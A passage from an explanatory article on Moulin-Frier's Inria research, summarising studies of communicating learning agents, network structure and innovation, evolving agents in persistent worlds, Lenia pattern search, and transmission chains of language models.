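2. The leader draws a goal at random, looks along that goal's row in its table, and sends a message, favouring those with a high expected reward.
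3. The follower looks down that message's column in its own table and picks a goal in the same way.
4. Both agents pursue their goals. Each then moves the cell it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it has received for that pairing in the latest batch of episodes.

The agents are not rewarded for agreeing, but if a message happens to lead both to the same two-landmark goal, they are more likely to succeed. Each then raises the value of the matching cell in its table, which makes both more likely to use the message that way again. Each agent uses the same table to send and receive messages, so what it learns as a follower changes what it sends as a leader. The "reflex" speakers in Moulin-Frier's deictic games lacked this link between receiving and sending, and they never developed a common code.

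Nisioti and colleagues then tested the two agents by giving them the same goal. Agents that had chosen their goals independently in training scored 0.83, and those that had played the game scored 0.914. Centralised training, in which the experimenters imposed a common goal in every episode, gave 0.917. Communication thus closed nearly all of a modest gap. In its plain-language summary, ECOCURL states that agents with different goals "cannot coordinate", but here they did worse without failing outright. Imposing a common goal in only half of the episodes gave 0.913. The gap grew when all the goals needed two agents, and it vanished in a room with three landmarks, where agents agree by chance more often.

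The independent agents seem to have done worse mainly because they had too few episodes in which they could practise cooperating. Nisioti and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the agents could not tell a bad attempt from an impossible one, as when each needs the other at a different landmark. When shown both goals, the agents learned to recognise the impossible combinations but scored no better.

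Learning progress, the signal that guided the babbling infant, did not help either. An agent's success at a shared goal depends on what its partner does, which made the estimates of progress so noisy that the agents chose almost at random. Inria acknowledges that this signal was expected, in the project's proposal, to be a general remedy for the problems of learning alongside other learners.

When the reward for shared goals was four times that for individual ones, some followers learned to respond to a leader's message about an individual goal by choosing a shared goal that included it, instead of agreeing on the same goal. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that your housemate is buying pasta and deciding to get the sauce.

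The messages also have no parts, so an agent that knows the signal for the white and purple landmarks learns nothing from it about the signal for white and blue. The game therefore supports ECOCURL's first hypothesis and has little bearing on the second. By Inria's account, two other studies from the project come closer to the second hypothesis. In one, an "architect" that knows the task but cannot act guides a "builder" that can act but does not know the task, and the protocol they develop also works for new tasks. In the other, Karch's agents invent a shared language of drawings that has some compositional structure. Neither study involves the growing series of cooperative skills that the third hypothesis predicts.

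### Why a group can share too much

In a 2016 experiment with people, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found that partly connected groups were more inventive than groups in which everyone shared everything. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in groups of artificial agents that learn from each other, using a method they named SAPIENS.

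Ten agents each play their own copy of WordCraft, a game in which the player combines two elements to make a new one, such as earth and water to make mud. More advanced elements bring larger rewards. Every agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict the future reward of each action from a store of past experiences. After an episode, an agent may copy a random sample of its store into its neighbours' stores. There were three tasks:

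- *One path.* Each new element leads to the next, and there are no wrong turnings.
- *Merging paths.* Two paths, A and B, each lead to a decent reward. The best reward lies on a third path, which opens only to an agent that stops partway along both and combines what it has made.
- *Ten paths.* Only one of ten separate paths leads to the best reward.

Nisioti and colleagues compared four networks. In the fully connected network, each agent shares with all the others. In the ring, each agent shares only with the agents next to it. The small-world network has tight clusters with a few long-distance links. In the dynamic network, the agents are grouped in pairs, and occasionally one agent visits another pair for ten episodes. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which at least one of the ten agents found the best solution.

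| Network | One path | Merging paths | Ten paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Small-world | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| No sharing | 100% | 40% | 0% |

(The 65% comes from the article's text; its table of results has 75%.)

The contents of the agents' stores help to explain the zeros. In a fully connected group, each agent's store is varied, but all the stores contain much the same experiences, so in the first two tasks the group as a whole has fewer different experiences. On the merging paths, such a group soon settles on the end of A or B. In the dynamic network, one pair can follow A while another follows B, and a visitor can then bring a pair the experiences it lacks from the other path. Fully connected groups did not solve the problem even with 50 agents.

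With ten paths, variety explains only part of the results. Agents that shared nothing had the least varied experience as a group, less varied even than the fully connected group's, because there was too much for them to explore separately. Nisioti and colleagues think that a group also needs small units that can follow up a promising path quickly, and the dynamic network provides both variety and such units.

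The result for ten paths is stronger, because the dynamic network did significantly better than every other arrangement. On the merging paths, its lead over agents that shared nothing was not statistically significant, and Nisioti and colleagues had tuned the timing of the visits on that task. Short, frequent visits worked best with ten paths but badly on the merging paths, where they mixed the group too fast. Changing the network is therefore not a general solution. It is also uncertain how far the explanation applies to people, who cannot copy memories to each other and sometimes adopt an idea for social approval.

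### More agents and richer goals

Both experiments date from 2022 and use small reinforcement-learning agents that start with no knowledge. A SAPIENS agent's network has two layers of 64 artificial neurons. In its final account of ECOCURL, Inria considers coordinating curious agents tractable for small groups, but leaves open how to extend the solution to many agents and more expressive goals.

The goal-coordination game shows why that is hard. Its tables need a row for every goal, so someone has to list the goals in advance, whereas a fully autotelic agent would invent its own. Training took about four times as long with 21 shared and individual goals as with 6. Centralised training also slowed down, so the extra time went into learning to reach more goals, not into agreeing on them. The two agents also reached shared goals largely because each tended to go to the same landmark of a pair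 every time. Nisioti and colleagues expect this to stop working in larger groups, where agents would need a memory and would have to consider the messages while acting, not only when choosing a goal.

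## Simulated evolution, populations of language models and his views on AI

In the goal-coordination game, the designers supplied a list of goals, and the room returned to its starting state before every episode. From 2023 on, Moulin-Frier increasingly worked with simulations that need less of this preparation. In some, a population evolves in an environment where the changes it makes persist. Others start with only a grid of cells and no agents. He also began to use language models, which already produce language, to study what happens to a text when many of them pass it on.

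### Worlds that never reset

Programs that evolve neural networks usually work in rounds. In each round, every network controls an agent for a while, then the program scores the agents, creates the next generation from the best ones, and resets the world to its initial state. Nature has no such rounds or resets, so animals that eat all the food leave none for their young.

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier built a simulation without rounds or scores, in which thousands of agents look for food on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. An agent that keeps its energy high enough for long enough produces a child beside it, whose neural network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Food grows mainly next to other food, so a patch that agents strip bare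 recovers slowly. The population therefore changes the environment that determines which agents survive and reproduce, a feedback known as *eco-evolutionary dynamics*.

Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, and the main analysis follows one of the other two for a million time steps. In that run, agents that travelled in straight lines did well while food was plentiful. When food ran short, other agents appeared that stayed beside a patch of it and let it spread before eating, and the two types coexisted from then on.

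Hamon and colleagues then took 50 agents from the end of the run and tested each one alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine showed more restraint when food was plentiful. When the agents could reproduce during the test, consumption rose as newcomers arrived, then fell again as the group spread out. So some restraint had evolved without being rewarded, though only in a minority of agents. The other surviving run took a different course.

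### When parents feed their young

These agents leave their children next to them, so a parent that leaves food uneaten may be helping its own offspring. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) studied a more direct kind of help by testing when parents would evolve to give food to their young. The study won the best paper award in its track at the 2025 EvoStar conference.

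According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping should spread if

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the one who receives help, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. In the simulation a child is a near-copy of its only parent, so r is almost 1 and the benefit only has to exceed the cost. Between a human parent and child r is one half, so help of this kind should evolve more easily in the simulation than in a species like ours.

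A plant gives an agent 20 units of energy. A newborn has 65 units, and an agent needs 85 to reproduce and loses 30 when it does. An agent can give 20 units to a neighbour it is facing. Agents can see which neighbours are infants (younger than 100 time steps) and which are their own offspring, but nothing in the program makes them treat either group differently. They do not learn during their lives, so only evolution can change what they do.

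Taylor-Davies and colleagues could not directly set how much being fed helped infants, so they made infancy harder by letting infants draw less energy from a plant or by making some of their attempts to eat or move fail. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps. In runs where fed infants outlived unfed ones by a wider margin, agents fed each other more often. They also favoured their own offspring more, even after the researchers corrected for how often parents happened to face their children.

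The size of the benefit explained about 25% of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale) and 12% of the variation in favouritism. The estimate of the benefit is imperfect, because an infant that dies early has less time to receive food. The stronger evidence for kin selection is that the amount of feeding and the favouritism rose together, and each explained 71% of the variation in the other.

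The team then removed two possible causes separately. In one set of runs, agents could no longer see which infants were theirs. In the other, newborns appeared at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the effect, but random birthplaces did so considerably more. Parents therefore seem to have fed their own children largely because they were nearby. ECOCURL's plain-language summary mentions only kin recognition, the less important of the two causes.

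### Searching for creatures in Lenia

In all these worlds the programmer still decides what a body is and how it eats. Lenia, Bert Chan's cellular automaton, has no bodies to begin with. Each cell holds a number A between 0 and 1. At every step the cell takes a weighted average of its surroundings, and a growth function turns this average into a positive or negative number U. The cell then changes to

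A + dt × U

where dt is a small step size, and any result below 0 or above 1 is cut off at that limit. Under a few rules, compact patterns form and glide across the grid. Most rules leave the grid empty or fill it, and the gliders that people had found by hand tended to fall apart when they hit something.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for sturdier patterns with a relative of the method that had driven the babbling infant. Here the goal is a place on the grid instead of a sound, and the program looks for a rule (132 numbers) and a starting pattern that will get there in 50 steps:

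1. The program picks a goal, usually a little beyond the places that earlier patterns have reached.
2. It retrieves the rule and starting pattern that came closest.
3. It adjusts them through many small changes that reduce the error, while it scatters obstacles at random over half of the grid.
4. It tests the result on 20 obstacle layouts and stores it with the place it reached.

A pattern counted as robust if it held together for longer than in training, moved, and survived at least 95% of its obstacle tests. The table compares ten runs of this search with ten runs that tried rules at random. Each method had a budget of about 117,000 simulations.

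| | Curiosity-driven search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Robust ones among them | 261 | 20 |
| Moving patterns that stayed fast among obstacles (speed above 1) | 91 | 0 |

The search found far more moving patterns than the random search did, including all the fast ones. But a moving pattern from the random search was at least as likely to be robust (20 of 30, against 261 of 486), so the basic obstacle test alone does not show that the search makes individual patterns sturdier. In harder tests, though, the search's best patterns coped much better with moving obstacles than the best random or handmade ones. Many of the 261 robust patterns are probably close relatives, since each attempt starts from an earlier result. One of the ten runs produced no robust pattern.

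A pattern has no sensors, so it can detect an obstacle only through the damage it suffers. When it hits one, it loses part of its shape and turns as the missing part grows back. Hamon and colleagues saw the same turn when they erased part of a pattern by hand with no obstacle present. Some patterns also kept their shape when others of the same kind came close, and some collisions produced a third individual. The researchers call this a primitive form of "sensorimotor agency", meaning that a pattern forms and maintains itself and behaves in a useful way towards its surroundings. Their tests, which they acknowledge are specific to Lenia, measure survival and movement.

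### What conserving mass adds

In Lenia matter can appear from nothing and vanish again, which is why so many patterns explode or die. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, removed this possibility. They treat the number in a cell as an amount of matter and U as an attraction, so that matter flows towards cells with a higher U. In the simplest version, with one kind of matter, the flow is

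F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A

where ∇ gives the direction and steepness of the increase. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 as a cell fills up, so that in crowded cells the second term takes over and pushes matter outwards. Whatever leaves one cell arrives in others, and the total never changes.

Plantec and colleagues ran the same 105 random rule sets in both systems for 150 steps. Flow-Lenia mostly produced compact patterns, while Lenia mostly produced empty grids or patterns that spread everywhere. They judged this by eye, but the contrast is large. Simple evolutionary algorithms could also produce Flow-Lenia patterns that move in one direction or get around obstacles. In Lenia, the obstacle task had needed the elaborate search described above, though the comparison is not quite fair because a Flow-Lenia pattern cannot vanish when something hits it.

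Matter can also carry part of its rule as it moves, so patterns with different rules can share one grid. Where they meet, the rule that brings more matter into a cell is more likely to take it over. In runs of 500,000 steps with random mutations, the rules branched into what look like family trees, and some branches died out.

The team expected evolution to be more active if patterns had to find food, or if the program kept removing matter and adding new patterns. They measured this with "evolutionary activity", a score that grows with each species' mass and how long it persists. Both variants scored higher than the plain version. But total mass was no longer constant in the variants, and when the team divided the scores by it, the order reversed. The plain version now had the highest average, and the variant with continual replacement scored far below the others. The team does not treat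 this result as final, partly because they counted any two rules that differed even slightly as separate species.

### The telephone game

A child in these simulations inherits a network or a rule, but people also learn from each other. Psychologists have long studied what people pass on this way with *transmission chains*, in which each participant receives the previous one's output and passes on a new version, as in the game of telephone. The content in human chains often drifts towards certain forms, called *cultural attractors*, wherever it starts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Perez, Kovač and colleagues replaced the people with language models.

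They started from 20 texts by humans, including scientific abstracts, and gave every model in a chain the same one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. Each chain had 50 steps and used a single model. There were six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. With five chains for every combination, the main experiment comprised 1,800 chains. At each step the team measured four properties:

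- *toxicity*, the probability from 0 to 1 that a text is rude or disrespectful, as estimated by a classifier
- *positivity*, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive)
- *difficulty*, roughly the years of schooling a reader needs
- *length* in characters

To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value in the original text:

final value = I + s × initial value

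If s is 0, every text ends at the same value, and if s is 1, the differences between the original texts remain unchanged. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − s. Its position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s). With invented values of 300 characters for I and 0.4 for s, the attractor has a strength of 0.6 and lies at 500 characters. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,100 after one chain of 50 steps, to 740 after a second and to 596 after a third.

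Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this method, but a line with any slope between −1 and 1 implies one. A single attractor also describes some results badly, since positivity gathered around two values with both Llama models. The differences in attractor strength are more informative. The "continue" task had stronger attractors than "take inspiration", which had stronger ones than "rephrase", and a further experiment that varied only the freedom of the task confirmed that freer tasks had stronger attractors. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the properties and quickly fell close to zero. On average, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

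A model's first output may not predict its later ones, which is the most practical result for anyone choosing a model. On the "take inspiration" task, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic texts than the smaller Llama, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Perez and colleagues conclude that rating single answers, as developers usually do in training and testing, cannot show how a model will behave when its output becomes the next model's input.

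Newer models have replaced all six, so the positions of these attractors are mainly of historical interest. The method is easy to repeat, and others have extended it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports on chains of 100 steps, after which people read either the original or the final version. It concludes that the chain filters information in ways that readers may overlook or even reward.

### Groups that talk and invent

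The telephone game grew out of a more general tool, open-source software that Perez, Léger and colleagues released with *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024). The user arranges language models in a network, gives them personalities and tells them what to do with their neighbours' stories. In the first trials, ten models exchanged stories for ten generations. The stories grew more alike in every network, fastest when every model was connected to every other and slowest in a ring, which matches earlier research on human groups. When half of the models were told to be creative and half were told not to be, the group behaved more like an all-creative one. Each condition had only five runs, and Perez and colleagues call the results preliminary.

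In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti and co-authors returned to the question behind SAPIENS, using language models that played Little Alchemy 2, which, like WordCraft, is a game of combining elements. According to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), the game has 720 elements and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work, so blind guessing succeeds about once in 75 attempts. Inria reports that, as in SAPIENS, groups of language models did better when they did not share everything all the time. The language models had an advantage over the SAPIENS agents, because their training data covers what water does to earth and may even include lists of solutions to the game.

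Two more recent papers by other researchers go further. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the same game, with simulated players that approximate human choices, but lets the rules for sharing depend on the state of the group. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, puts language models into a world much like Hamon's, where they need energy, reproduce and die, and where the texts they write outlast them. The paper reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government, but the models' training data already included descriptions of all of these.

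Moulin-Frier's project raises a similar objection to its own experiments. Inria describes language models as "disembodied", and they acquire their skill at combining words from training instead of developing it as they perceive and act. ECOCURL was meant to explain how that skill arises. A population of language models can therefore show how culture changes once language exists, but not how language began. The project suggests giving such models simulated bodies, or using them only to analyse the signals that simpler agents invent.

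Nisioti has since co-written a more optimistic paper. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language models with lasting memory and tools could become a new medium for artificial life. Words might gain new meaning as the agents use them to act in a shared environment, and researchers could ask the agents why they did something.

### What he says about AI

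His fullest statements about AI are in the ECOCURL texts. The summary contrasts today's AI systems, whose abilities depend on goals and data that people chose, with language and technology, which no one designed. The long-term ambition is to build systems that discover new skills through their interactions. He also sees AI as "a family of computational tools" for studying the origins of evolution and culture, including those of our own species.

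He presented this view to a wider public in an August 2024 article on artificial life that he co-wrote for *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*. He had given interviews to an Inria podcast, *Désassemblons le numérique*, in 2022 and to the France Culture programme *La Science, CQFD* in 2023.

His concerns about AI are mostly cultural. People and language models increasingly exchange information, norms and goals, and the project studies whether such mixed populations will drift towards the same attractors as purely human ones or towards new ones. It also studies how language models affect which topics, values and styles spread, and what kinds of networks could limit homogenisation, polarisation or a decline in the quality of information. These are open questions, and the project does not predict any of these outcomes. Its texts take no position on catastrophic risk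 from AI or on regulation.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment on such questions, in which people and AI agents take turns in the same creative-writing chains.

### The programme since 2025

Besides mixed populations, the programme that Inria set out when ECOCURL ended includes work on curiosity. Moulin-Frier's earlier models took curiosity as given, and he now wants to find out in which environments it would evolve. Hamon's doctoral thesis offers a first hint. Agents that learned in a world of combinable objects began to explore in a way that resembled curiosity, although they received no reward for exploring.

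A third line of research would turn the curiosity-driven search algorithms into teams of artificial scientists. Several agents would explore the same system, share their findings, and report their progress and uncertainty, while human researchers guide them and interpret the results. Cvjetko's August 2026 paper belongs to this line. Alongside the computational biology work in Lyon, the fisheries project will test whether the evolutionary simulations can help predict a real ecosystem.

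The most distant goal is still a single simulation of all three levels of ORIGINS. It would need a changing climate, bodies and brains that evolve, and agents that alter the world their descendants inherit. Long simulations on this scale take a lot of computing power, and there is no agreed way to measure whether one keeps producing anything new. So far, each study has devised its own measure after seeing its results.
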